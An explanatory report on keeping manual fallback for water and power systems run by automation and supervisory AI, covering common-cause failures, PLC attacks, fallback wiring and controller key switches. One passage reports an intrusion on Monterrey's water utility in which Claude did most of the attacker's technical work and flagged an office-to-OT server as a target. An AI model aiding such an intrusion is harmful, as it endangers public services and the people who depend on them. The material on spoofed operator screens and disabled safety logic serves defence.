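# Manual fallback for critical infrastructure run by AI and automation: why it is kept and how it is tested

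## What is manual fallback, and how much infrastructure does AI run?

Manual fallback is the equipment, people and procedures that keep a service such as water or electricity running under human control when its automation fails or operators stop trusting it. Most such services now depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment such as pumps, breakers, fans and locks. Some operators have begun to add artificial intelligence to these systems. What people can still do by hand depends on which part of the OT or AI has failed.

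The pump stands in an invented town of 20,000 people who use 5,000 cubic metres of water a day. It lifts treated water into a tower that holds 2,500 cubic metres, half a day's supply, and gravity carries the water from there to the town. Twelve sewage pumping stations carry the used water away, and each overflows after two hours without pumping.

At two in the morning, when electricity is cheap, a model that has learned the town's water use sets a target of filling the water tower to 90% by six. This is an example of supervisory AI, a learned model or AI agent that advises operators, sets targets for controllers or commands equipment. The operator on shift can ignore the model or switch it off, and the tower then fills to the level the staff chose before.

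The target level goes to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the central system operators use to monitor and control many sites. An operator can enter a different level there or switch the pump on remotely. Either instruction travels over a network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that directly switches equipment at the pumping station. The PLC repeatedly compares the tower's water level with the target and turns the pump on or off accordingly. A technician at the PLC's cabinet can change its settings or make it start the pump whatever the water level. The PLC's own checks normally still apply in that case, such as one that stops the pump when the suction pipe runs dry.

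A controller starts a motor by sending a small current to the motor starter, a heavy switch that connects the motor to the mains and trips if the motor overloads. At the starter, many pump panels have a selector marked "hand", "off" and "auto". In the "hand" position, a typical selector closes the starter without the controller, so the pump runs even if the controller has failed or an intruder has rewritten its program. The pump will keep running after the tower is full unless a separate float switch stops it, so somebody has to watch the level.

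Below the starter is the machine itself, where people can open and close valves with a handwheel but cannot do the motor's work. Lifting the town's average flow to a tower 40 metres above the pump would take about 23 kilowatts before losses, and a person turning a crank can sustain perhaps a tenth of a kilowatt. Without electricity, the town needs a diesel engine or water that is already uphill.

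### Four things called "manual"

Operators and vendors use the word "manual" for at least four arrangements along this path. Each needs different things to be in working order.

| What "manual" can mean | What happens at the pump | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| AI off, ordinary automation on | The controller keeps the tower between fixed levels | Controller, sensors, power |
| Remote command from a control room | An operator clicks the pump on and off | SCADA, network, usually the controller, power |
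| Local manual control | Someone at the site turns the selector to "hand" | Motor starter, power, a person on site |
| Purely mechanical operation | Someone turns a valve by handwheel or starts a diesel pump | A person on site, and fuel or water uphill |

Writing about AI mostly concerns the top row. When Google moved its data-centre cooling to direct AI control, DeepMind (2018), its AI laboratory, listed "rules and heuristics" as the backup when the system leaves AI mode, so an older program takes over rather than a person. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, distinguish the two kinds of fallback in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, which recommends being able to return any process that AI runs to "traditional automation or manual" control.

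Other texts are less precise. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel by Khuhro, a senior vice-president at the grid-software company OATI, describes how the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, envisions the future control room. AI helps at every step, with "manual control authority preserved". This means the operator keeps the authority to decide, but not necessarily the ability to open a breaker with the network down, which depends on wiring and staffing. A utility can truthfully promise manual control while having only the kinds in the first two rows of the table.

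One person can look after the whole town when the AI is off but the controllers still work. Local manual control still works if SCADA is lost, but it needs someone at the panel, and there are 12 sewage stations besides the pump. The rows are therefore not a ranking. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme for power grids, railways and air traffic in which a system under full AI control must be able to step down through lower levels of automation after a fault, as far as the finest control a person can exercise. An operator would normally want to go down only as far as the failure requires.

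### Fallback, override and shutdown

An override is a human command that takes priority over an automatic one while the automation is still running. For example, an operator might fill the tower early because the town expects a large fire-fighting draw tonight, and the controller would resume its usual work afterwards. Fallback begins when the automation is unavailable or operators no longer trust it, and people have to make the decisions it used to make, for hours or perhaps weeks. An override button may not help then, because it often runs through the same SCADA system that has failed.

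Emergency shutdown, by contrast, is meant to make equipment safe by stopping it, which also stops the service. That is nearly always the right response for a factory press, but the town's water system can stay shut down only for a limited time. A full tower lasts about 12 hours at average demand. After that, the taps and fire hydrants lose pressure, and dirty groundwater can enter leaking pipes. If the sewage stations stop, sewage comes up in streets or runs into the river after two hours.

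Operators sometimes have to stop part of a system as the first step of a fallback. If a chemical dosing pump runs out of control, the operator should shut it off at once. But if the chemical was chlorine, the plant is then sending out water with no fresh disinfectant, and someone must dose it another way or warn the public.

Electricity is even harder to interrupt, because so many other services depend on it, including the town's water pumps. "Our whole life depends on whether or not energy is available," the economist Ismael Arciniegas Rueda says in RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. This dependence is the main reason that an off switch, a natural safeguard for many AI systems, is not enough for one that helps run a utility, where somebody also has to be able to keep the water moving once the AI is off.

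### What AI does in infrastructure now

When a utility's AI system fails, the effect depends on where the system's output goes. An advising system gives its output to a person, so staff have to spend more time on the work without it. A system that sets targets sends them to a controller, which keeps using the last target after the system fails, even though that target may be wrong within hours. A commanding system operates the equipment directly, so something else has to take over immediately.

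Nearly all the named examples of AI on power grids are advisory. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, uses AI agents daily to check outage requests, the applications that owners make to take generators or lines out of service. According to Khuhro, whose company built the system, the agents check more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Reviewing the requests takes analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages, and the reviewers make the final decision. *Here, at last*, the notice for a session on the project at the DISTRIBUTECH industry conference, presents the system as a leap because market-ready products for the grid had until then been confined to customer chatbots, forecasting and other low-risk uses. Both accounts are promotional, but they describe the product as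 an aid to reviewers, and a vendor has little reason to understate what its product does.

Europe's best-documented case is GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch and German grid operator TenneT. It predicts which lines will carry too much current up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans for relieving them, listing the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, one of whom works at TenneT, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room and describe the field as "still in its infancy". In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the state's main grid operator, also presents machine learning as decision support for operators. More ambitious uses are largely at the research stage. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that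 several of the 278 projects the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 focus on grid operations, including an EPRI project on AI agents for local distribution networks.

RAND also reports that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening switches around it, so this may be the closest AI comes to controlling a public grid. However, conventional protection relays have been opening breakers without a learned model for decades.

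Water utilities have mostly started from the same point but gone a little further. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes models that suggest chemical doses and blower speeds based on what worked under similar conditions. Operators receive the suggestions on a phone, often at shift change, and accept or decline them. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* reports that two utilities near Washington, D.C., WSSC Water and Prince William Water, are leading a 31-month project to pilot operator-support AI at one treatment plant each. Alexander and Edwards (2026), in *Water utilities aren’t just adopting AI. They’re setting the standard*, report that Virginia's Hampton Roads Sanitation District, which has 14 wastewater plants, has piloted generative AI to cut its use of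 power and chemicals. Alexander, who heads AI at the water-technology company Xylem, states the rule as "AI recommends. Humans decide."

That rule already has exceptions. RLTune, which the startup RLCore launched in 2026, changes chemical doses, pump settings and blower speeds by itself, as often as every few minutes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and scoring the results. It runs on top of a plant's existing controls, so it belongs with the systems that set targets. Operators can always take over because, as chief executive Ganesh Rao says in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, "we don't think the world is ready for a completely autonomous AI algorithm." His example is a televised football game, when an operator would expect a jump in load that the software would not predict. Rao expected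 savings of 15% to 20% on one customer's power bill, but that figure came from a simulation.

Water Online (2026) describes an agent that would write a new oxygen target straight to the PLC and log its reasons for a manager to read later. The column cites a real-world precedent in Cuxhaven, Germany, where an early form of this logic cut the energy used for aeration (blowing air into sewage) by 30%, according to a Xylem case study.

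Research on the same idea is more cautious than the marketing. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than two years of logs from a filtration pilot at the water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, with 480 sensor channels read once a second. The learning agent predicts membrane pressure, water temperature and cloudiness, but takes no action on the plant. The team tested it on replayed recordings as a step toward control. Martha White, a co-author, also co-founded RLCore, so the company and the researchers know of each other's work.

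Clear cases of AI in control come from buildings and industry. Google's cooling system at first made recommendations that staff vetted and carried out. By 2018 it was applying its own settings within fixed safety limits, and DeepMind specified that a human override would always take precedence. RAND's economists studied a similar program for commercial and industrial buildings and likened it to cruise control for heating and cooling.

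The strongest recent example is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there, a step in which a liquid called amine strips corrosive gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa's own early results show 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and a large drop in manual intervention by operators. That drop improves efficiency, and Yokogawa lists it as a benefit, but it also gives operators less practice.

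### How much of it is AI?

AI runs very little critical infrastructure. Conventional automation (controllers with fixed programs, SCADA, relays and timers) runs nearly all of it. Even at Fadhili, the AI agents work with a conventional control system.

Estimates of how many water utilities use AI vary because they measure different things. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023) found that 12 of 49 large US water utilities, or 24%, had used some form of AI. Xylem's 2025 estimate, repeated in Gadget's *Water management needs AI*, was that about 15% of large water utilities worldwide used AI, rising to 30% by 2026. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 people in the industry, found that 2% of utilities were using AI at scale.

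"Using AI" can also mean office work. Nearly 70% of the staff at DC Water, the utility of the US capital, use AI tools, for work that AWWA's *An AI series* (2026) describes as repetitive administration and summaries. None of these figures counts only the plants where a learned model sets targets or moves equipment. Probably a few per cent of water utilities at most use AI this way, and the share is probably smaller on transmission grids. *Market Insight*, from the consultancy Verdantix, finds that AI is spreading in grid forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control.

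How much infrastructure AI runs can depend heavily on how AI is defined. CISA and ASD's ACSC count ladder logic, the simple notation engineers have long used to program PLCs, as a form of AI that involves no machine learning. By that definition, AI has run the town's pump for decades. If AI means only a learned model or agent, the pump most likely has none. The same agencies note that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies or balance loads, so AI can arrive inside a replacement part without anyone deciding to give it control of the plant.

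Most recorded cases of manual fallback therefore involve ordinary controllers and networks that failed or were attacked. Any lesson for supervisory AI is an inference from these cases, and it is safest where the AI sits on top of the same controllers and fails along with them.

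## Why is a backup computer not enough?

The usual protection against a failed controller is a second controller that takes over. This works well against faults that affect one machine at a time, such as a dead power supply, but badly against a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Two controllers running the same program will both mishandle any input the program cannot deal with, and an intruder who has the password for one probably has it for the other.

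The main and backup systems that prepare flight plans for British air traffic controllers both failed on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces both failures to a single valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. To find where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, the main system searched the airline's original plan for DVL, the code for Deauville in France. It found DVL, but there the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. This made the aircraft seem to leave the UK before entering it, so the system treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as designed. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

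The main system and its backup were both down within about 20 seconds. According to BTW Media, the backup had its own power and data feeds but the same hardware and software as the main system. Staff then typed in flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

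### How much a second controller helps

In reliability engineering, the beta factor (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose that each of two identical controllers at the example town's pump is out of action 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be out together 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or less than an hour a year.

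If a tenth of the failures hit both controllers, the pair is out of action for a tenth of 1%, or 0.1%, of the time. Each controller's other 0.9% is still independent, and two such outages coincide for 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of the time. The total is 0.108%, nearly eleven times the independent figure. For *n* identical units, each out of action for a fraction *q* of the time, all are out together for a fraction βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ, where β is the fraction of failures that hit every unit. The first term does not contain *n*, so adding units cannot reduce it.

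| Arrangement at the pump | Share of time with no control | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two identical controllers, all failures independent | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two identical controllers, a tenth of failures in common | 0.108% | 9.5 hours |
| Three identical controllers, a tenth of failures in common | 0.100% | 8.8 hours |
| Two identical controllers and a manual path that fails one time in ten | 0.011% | 57 minutes |

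The manual path in the last row fails ten times as often as a controller, but it helps because it fails for different reasons. On these figures, even adding a manual path that failed nine times in ten would reduce the chance of total failure slightly more than adding a third controller (to 0.097% rather than 0.100%).

A tenth is a reasonable guess for ordinary equipment, though it may be low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. At 20%, the town's two controllers would be out at the same time for about 18 hours a year. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment.

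That study covers valves, fire dampers, detectors and transmitters, not controllers. Software is probably worse in one respect, because two copies of a program given the same input will normally do the same thing, while two valves from the same batch may corrode at different speeds. For a fault like the one in the flight-planning system, β is close to one. A deliberate attack is even harder to put into the formula, since the attacker chooses when to act and can hit both machines.

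The table's row for the manual path is also correct only if that path is actually separate from the automatic one. A power cut stops the town's pump in both "hand" and "auto", and a flood that ruins the controller's cabinet may also ruin the motor starter beside it.

### Would a different computer do?

A backup can differ from the main system without being manual. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy on how different a backup must be from a reactor's digital systems. Where a plant needs a second way to perform a function, the policy accepts either automatic or manual action, provided the applicant documents why the same failure is unlikely to disable both. For the most important safety functions, the policy also calls for displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the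 digital system. These need not be hardwired, and an applicant may propose another approach if the plant's design is safe enough.

A utility could buy its backup controller from a different manufacturer and have a different team program it. This would protect against many software faults, but less well against an attacker, because the two controllers would probably still share a network, and perhaps passwords and a contractor.

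Recent attacks on US infrastructure show that using a backup from a different manufacturer may help little. In a campaign that began in November 2023, attackers linked to Iran compromised at least 75 devices from one manufacturer, Unitronics. The 2026 campaign is broader. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory known as AA26-097A, reports attacks on controllers from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. Anyone could reach the targets from the internet, whatever their brand. Weak passwords can be another shared weakness. In the July 2026 attacks on water utilities in at least seven states, summarised by Mondaq (2026), intruders locked operators out by changing the devices' passwords and network addresses.

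A shared contractor is a less visible link between the main controller and its backup. Many small utilities pay an outside firm to program and maintain their controllers remotely, and one of the firm's accounts may give access to the main controller, the backup and a neighbouring town's equipment.

Even a stored copy of a controller's program may not be safe to restore. If an intruder changed the program months ago and staff have saved it since, the saved copy contains the change. The FBI and its partner agencies therefore tell utilities to check a backup for malicious logic before restoring it.

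### When the screens look normal

The calculation above assumes that somebody notices the failure and goes to the pump, but an attack may hide the failure. AA26-097A, which seven US agencies published in April 2026 and updated in July, reports that attackers altered the data on operators' screens. The attackers also changed controller programs in ways that disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning to the operators.

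The FBI found that the altered program at one victim still did its ordinary work. The attackers had kept the logic that other equipment depended on and added instructions that overrode the limits for safe operation. An operator checking whether the plant was running would have seen that it was. The US environmental regulator lists tampering with sensors through software among the disruptions victims reported (EPA, 2026). The agencies say operational disruption and financial loss followed in only a few cases.

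The same thing could happen in the example town. If an intruder makes the controller report that the tower is 85% full regardless of what the level sensor measures, the control-room screen, the operator's phone and the low-level alarm all use that false number. So does a backup controller that gets its reading from the first one. The tower can then run dry while every screen shows it as nearly full.

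A mechanical pressure gauge avoids this because it has no program. It contains a curved metal tube that straightens slightly as the pressure rises and turns a needle. If the gauge is fitted to the pipe between the pump and the tower, it also shows roughly how high the water is. When little water is moving, it reads about 3.9 bar if the water's surface is 40 metres above it, and about 0.1 bar less for each metre the level falls. Someone who reads 3.4 bar there while the screen shows a nearly full tower has good reason to distrust the screen. The gauge may be wrong instead, since needles stick, but it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the screen. A digital dial at the pump cannot replace the gauge if it displays a number from the controller.

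If screens showing false readings hid half of the joint failures until it was too late, manual control could work in at most the other half. The town's time without control would rise from 57 minutes a year to about five hours. Having someone regularly check an inexpensive gauge would prevent much of that increase.

### What AI changes

Supervisory AI adds some new ways for a main computer and its backup to fail from the same cause, and it makes existing ones more likely. The risks from drift, manipulated inputs and the use of one model at many sites are inferred from how learned models work, and no incident described here tests those inferences.

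A model drifts when conditions no longer match the data it was trained on. Suppose a new housing estate and a food factory raise the town's demand from 5,000 to 6,000 cubic metres a day. A full tower now lasts 10 hours instead of 12, but a model trained on the old pattern will keep setting targets for the old demand until somebody retrains it. A standby copy of the model will make the same mistake. It also won't take over, because a backup system typically steps in when the main one stops responding, and the main model is still responding, but with bad targets.

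Manipulated inputs have a similar effect. A conventional controller at the pump needs only the tower's level and a few safety signals, whereas a learned model may use hundreds of measurements, as the research system in Drayton Valley does. A faulty sensor or an intruder can distort the result through any of them, and an operator may find it hard to identify the cause.

Because the fixed-rule program underneath works differently from the model, switching the AI off protects well against drift and many strange inputs. It does not help when the level reading itself is false, since the old program acts on that reading too. The town then has to rely on a person to check the level with a gauge.

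If many utilities run the same supplier's model, a bad update can reach all of them overnight. Small utilities rely on borrowing staff and equipment from their neighbours in an emergency, which fails when the neighbours are in the same trouble. Ordinary controllers already carry this risk. In July, an attack hit more than 30 Minnesota water systems within two days.

The evidence that AI makes attacks easier is more direct. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes an intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, and got into the utility's office network in January. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology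 (OT) and no real knowledge of it, but Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment and flagged it as an important target. The attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

The AI mainly saved time and supplied background knowledge that the attacker lacked. Dragos concludes that the models offered no new capability specific to industrial systems. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, describes AI-enabled attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising investment in detection. Its finding that the attack used familiar methods and failed is more persuasive because it does less to promote those sales. Both assessments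 describe tools that attackers had early in 2026, and the models have improved quickly since.

By August, US agencies were warning about threats to the controllers themselves. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), co-written with four other US agencies, warns that attackers are using AI-generated tools against Siemens controllers in water, energy and other sectors. The agencies say AI greatly reduces the expertise and time this work takes. They judge that the attackers are probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption.

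The targets include safety controllers from the same product family. A safety controller is a separate device that shuts equipment down when a process becomes dangerous, so it is supposed to work even when the ordinary controller has failed or is under attack. If both come from one family, a method that an attacker develops against the ordinary controller may well work against the safety controller too. In the calculation, easier attacks increase the risk that the two devices share, and adding another device of the same kind does not reduce that risk.

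### Starting from the worst outcome

Most cybersecurity is meant to keep intruders out of a network. In cyber-informed engineering, a method from the US Department of Energy and its Idaho National Laboratory, designers work out what the equipment could do to people if an intruder got in, and then change the equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *GDO GRIP CIE Workbook* (2025) lists as the method's first principle that designers must understand which functions the system has to maintain and which consequences it has to prevent.

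The method takes its order of preference from workplace safety. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, then to substitute something less dangerous, then to build in a physical limit. Written procedures rank lower. They are usually cheap, as Idaho National Laboratory notes, but less effective. The consultancy 1898 & Co. gives mechanical interlocks, pressure relief valves and local manual overrides as examples of controls engineers can build in.

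Suppose the example town normally adds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre of water, and its dosing pump can deliver ten times that. A password, a firewall and an alarm all make an overdose less likely, but one intrusion may defeat all three. If the town instead fits a pump that can deliver only twice the normal dose at average flow, no command can produce the tenfold overdose. The smaller pump also leaves less room to raise the dose when the incoming water is unusually dirty.

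For the most consequential facilities, the laboratory offers a stricter version called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* lists its four phases, which in the town might go as follows:

1. *Consequence prioritisation.* The staff rank the worst physical outcomes. Sewage in the streets from all 12 pumping stations might come above a high electricity bill.
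2. *System-of-systems analysis.* They trace everything that the sewage pumps depend on, including the contractor who can log in to them.
3. *Consequence-based targeting.* They work out how an attacker would use those dependencies to stop all 12 stations together.
4. *Mitigations and protection.* They break the path, for instance by fitting each station with a float switch that starts the pump at high water without the controller.

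The float switch matters more than a thirteenth spare controller would, because a small crew could not reach all 12 stations within two hours. The best dissimilar backup is sometimes a simple automatic device like this one, with people kept for the tasks it cannot do. For example, a dosing pump with a limited output prevents an overdose, but someone has to keep the chlorine flowing by hand when the controller fails.

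Wright (2026), who manages the programme at Idaho, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Virginia Wright* that water utilities can still operate manually because their equipment is old, that this has limited the harm from cyberattacks, and that utilities should take care not to lose the ability as they modernise. Wright also reports that the American Water Works Association has published guidance on the method and that Idaho has built it into state funding for water projects. The testimony is good evidence that utilities can use the method, but it does not measure how much harm the method has prevented, and Wright is an advocate for it.

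### Do manual controls bring dangers of their own?

Every manual control is also a way to interfere with the equipment. Anyone who gets into the pumping station can turn the selector to "off" without a password. Turning it to "hand" also bypasses the controller's protective checks.

An intruder who has to reach equipment in person is more limited than one who can reach it over a network. Stopping all the town's sewage pumps by hand means getting into 12 sites, with a fair chance of being seen. An intruder on the network can stop them from another continent and then do the same in the next town. Locks and door alarms do much less against an employee with a key than against a stranger, but such an employee can often do damage through the control system as well.

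Human error is the more serious objection because it can happen without an attack. A technician may leave the selector in "hand" after a repair, and the controller then can't operate the pump for days. Even a protective switch can cause harm if staff misuse it. Some controllers have a physical switch whose "run" position blocks remote changes to the program, and AA26-097A recommends using it. But the July update adds that staff should check the program first, because the switch locks in whatever is loaded. Someone who hurries to turn it after an attack may prevent others from remotely correcting the attacker's program.

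In the earlier figures, adding the manual path to two controllers cuts the time without control from 9.5 hours a year to just under one. If mistakes with the manual controls stopped the pump for more than about 8.5 hours a year, the town would be better off without them. With only one controller, the manual path would save about 79 hours a year, so the objection is stronger at a site that already has good automatic backups. It also gets stronger as operators lose practice and the manual path fails more often than one time in ten.

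Hours are an imperfect measure, though. A selector left in the wrong position usually affects one pump, on a day when the screens work and colleagues are free to help. A common-cause failure can affect every site at once and last for weeks, so an hour of it may do far more harm. The air traffic failure suggests that people can take over safely if they can work slowly. Staff entered flight plans by hand that day, and restrictions kept the number of flights within what controllers could manage. The Civil Aviation Authority found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the day's events. A water utility is less free to turn customers away, so the size of the tower and the two hours at each sewage station matter as much as the skill of the person at the switch.

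## How are controls built so that people can take over?

A switch marked "hand" helps only if its wiring bypasses the part that has failed. At the example town's pump, the motor starter closes when current flows through its coil, and the hand-off-auto selector gives that current two routes. In "auto" it passes through a small relay that the PLC opens and closes. In "hand" it bypasses the relay. In "off" neither route is complete. The overload trip and the emergency stop button are on the wire that both routes share, so they can stop the motor in either "hand" or "auto".

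A pump with a variable-speed drive needs more care because the drive is a small computer that needs a speed as well as a start command. If the speed normally arrives over the network, the panel needs a knob or a preset speed for use in "hand".

A local/remote selector sets whether a machine takes commands from the buttons beside it or from the control room. In "local", only the buttons work, so nobody in the control room can start a pump that a technician is inspecting. Anyone working inside the machine should also lock off the power. If the technician forgets to turn the selector back to "remote" at one of the 12 sewage stations, the control room can't start that pump.

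Control drawings from Peel Region (2024), west of Toronto, show a sewage pumping station where backup float switches control the pumps through relays and timers. Once the water has fallen far enough, the timers stop the pumps one after another. Bypassing this backup with a selector on the panel sends an alarm to the programmable logic controller (PLC). Staff have to act on that alarm while the PLC still works, because a failed PLC can't pass it on.

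### When "manual" is only software

*Process Displays*, part of a Honeywell controller manual, describes a hand-off-auto switch that is a block of software. In its "hand" state, an operator runs the device from a screen. A separate "bypass" state covers manual operation from outside the controller. Pressing "hand" on the screen to run a pump still relies on the controller, so nothing happens if the controller has failed.

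A physical switch can also depend on a network. AWWU's *Local Control Stations and Miscellaneous Electrical Devices*, a specification from the water utility in Anchorage, Alaska, lists a hand-off-remote selector together with switch boxes for DeviceNet, an industrial network. If a selector's position reaches the pump's starter only over a network, the selector stops working when the network does. Each pump's wiring diagram shows whether its selector depends on the network, and a proof test with the PLC switched off confirms it.

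A manual button that worked through a PLC would have been little use in the July 2026 attacks on US water utilities, in which intruders locked operators out of their PLCs. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that some victims lost pressure or had flooding. How badly a utility suffered depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation and whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it.

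### The controller's key

Many PLCs have a key switch with three positions. "Run" blocks program changes, "program" lets staff load a new program, and "remote" usually lets them do so over the network. According to the security company Forescout, makers introduced the switch in the 1970s to stop local staff from making unwanted changes, and it became a defence against hackers only when PLCs were connected to networks. Forescout cites a 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia as proof that attackers exploit controllers left in program mode.

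Maintenance teams routinely leave the key in "program" or "remote" to save walking to the cabinet, Efficient Plant's *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode* reports. *Operating Mode Restriction*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, accepts either "run" or "remote" in normal operation and recommends taking the key away. The FBI and EPA are stricter and advise keeping the PLC in "run" except during an update. Their rule is safer because someone can change a program over the network in "remote" even while the PLC is running, according to the training site Inst Tools. But it would require 13 site visits whenever the town's contractor updated the pump and all the sewage stations.

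Some controllers have no physical switch and rely on a password, which an intruder may steal or change. For controllers with a switch, Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* recommends showing operators the switch's position on their screens, so they notice when somebody may be changing the program.

The key switch on a PLC usually protects only its program. When the switch is set to "run", SCADA or a supervisory AI can still send the PLC new targets, so the key does not protect against a bad target.

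### Valves that lose their power

Designers decide in advance what a valve will do when its power fails. In many air-driven valves, air pressure holds the valve against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring pushes the valve fully open or fully closed, depending on how the maker assembled it. A valve with an electric motor and no spring normally stays where it is.

A valve should fail in the position that does the least harm. A valve feeding chlorine into the town's water should probably fail closed, because an overdose can injure people quickly, although someone must then restore disinfection. The cooling-water valve on a diesel engine should fail open. The main valve below the tower should stay in place, since closing it would cut off the town's water and could send a pressure surge through the pipes. None of these choices protects against a false command, because a valve that receives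 a valid signal to close will close, whoever sent it.

A handwheel lets someone move a motor-driven valve after disengaging the motor, but turning it can be slow. Suppose a gate valve has to travel 300 millimetres and its screw moves 6 millimetres per turn. Closing it takes 50 turns, or 200 if a four-to-one gear is needed to make the wheel light enough to move. At 20 turns a minute, 200 turns take ten minutes. One person can do that to isolate a burst pipe, but could not keep adjusting the flow that way all night. Spring-driven valves often have no handwheel unless the buyer orders one.

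### Which protections stay on in "hand"

Turning the selector to "hand" removes every check that exists only in the PLC's program. Engineers therefore have to sort the automatic checks into those that a person should be able to take over and those that must keep working. At the town's pump, a sensible division would be:

| Automatic check | In "hand" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motor overload and overheating | Stays on | A burnt-out motor ends the fallback too |
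| Emergency stop | Stays on | Someone is now standing beside the machine |
| Dry suction pipe | Stays on, through a pressure switch wired into the "hand" route | Running dry can wreck the pump |
| Tower full | Float switch or alarm that works without the PLC | The operator may be called away |
| Target level and cheap-rate hours | Off | The operator now decides when to pump |
| Taking turns with a second pump | Off | The second pump may be out of order |

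A second Peel Region (2024) drawing explicitly applies the rule to motors, requiring that motor protection and leak detection "must not rely on any PLC/programmable controller".

Protections that can stop a vital service are hard to design. If a pressure switch fails and wrongly signals that a suction pipe is dry, the pump will not start, even in "hand". A keyed bypass for that one check solves the problem, provided that it raises an alarm and staff agree when to remove it. Sometimes keeping the service running is worth losing the machine. Fire pumps, for example, commonly have no ordinary overload trip, because getting water on a fire matters more than saving the motor. For the same reason, a utility might let a sewage pump overheat during a flood, but it should decide this beforehand rather than leave the decision to a tired technician.

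### Handing over without a jolt

Returning a valve to automatic control can upset a process that an operator has just steadied. Suppose a controller at the town's treatment works moves a valve to keep the flow at 200 cubic metres an hour, close to average demand. It uses proportional-integral control, a very common method, in which the valve's opening *u*, in per cent, is

*u* = Kₚ*e* + *I*, where *I* = Kᵢ∫*e* d*t*

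Here *e* is the error, the target flow minus the measured flow. The first term reacts to the present error. The stored term *I* adds up past errors and holds the valve at the right opening once the error is zero. Let Kₚ be 0.2 and Kᵢ be 0.02, with time in minutes, and let each per cent of opening pass 4 cubic metres an hour. The flow is on target with the valve at 50%, so *e* is 0 and *I* is 50.

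During a repair, an operator switches to manual and sets the valve to 40%. The flow drops to 160, so the error is 40. If the controller keeps adding up this error while it has no control of the valve, *I* grows by 0.8 a minute and reaches 74 after half an hour.

| On return to automatic after 30 minutes | Kₚ*e* | *I* | Valve moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored term kept growing | 8 | 74 | From 40% to 82% |
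| Stored term tracked the operator's setting | 8 | 32 | Not at all |

A valve that suddenly jumped to 82% open could burst a weak pipe, or stir up rust and turn the tap water brown. After eight hours in manual, *I*, the controller's running total of past errors, would be 434, although the valve can't open beyond 100%. Once the controller was back in automatic, the valve would stay fully open for about 74 minutes, until errors in the other direction had brought the total down. Engineers call this buildup integral windup.

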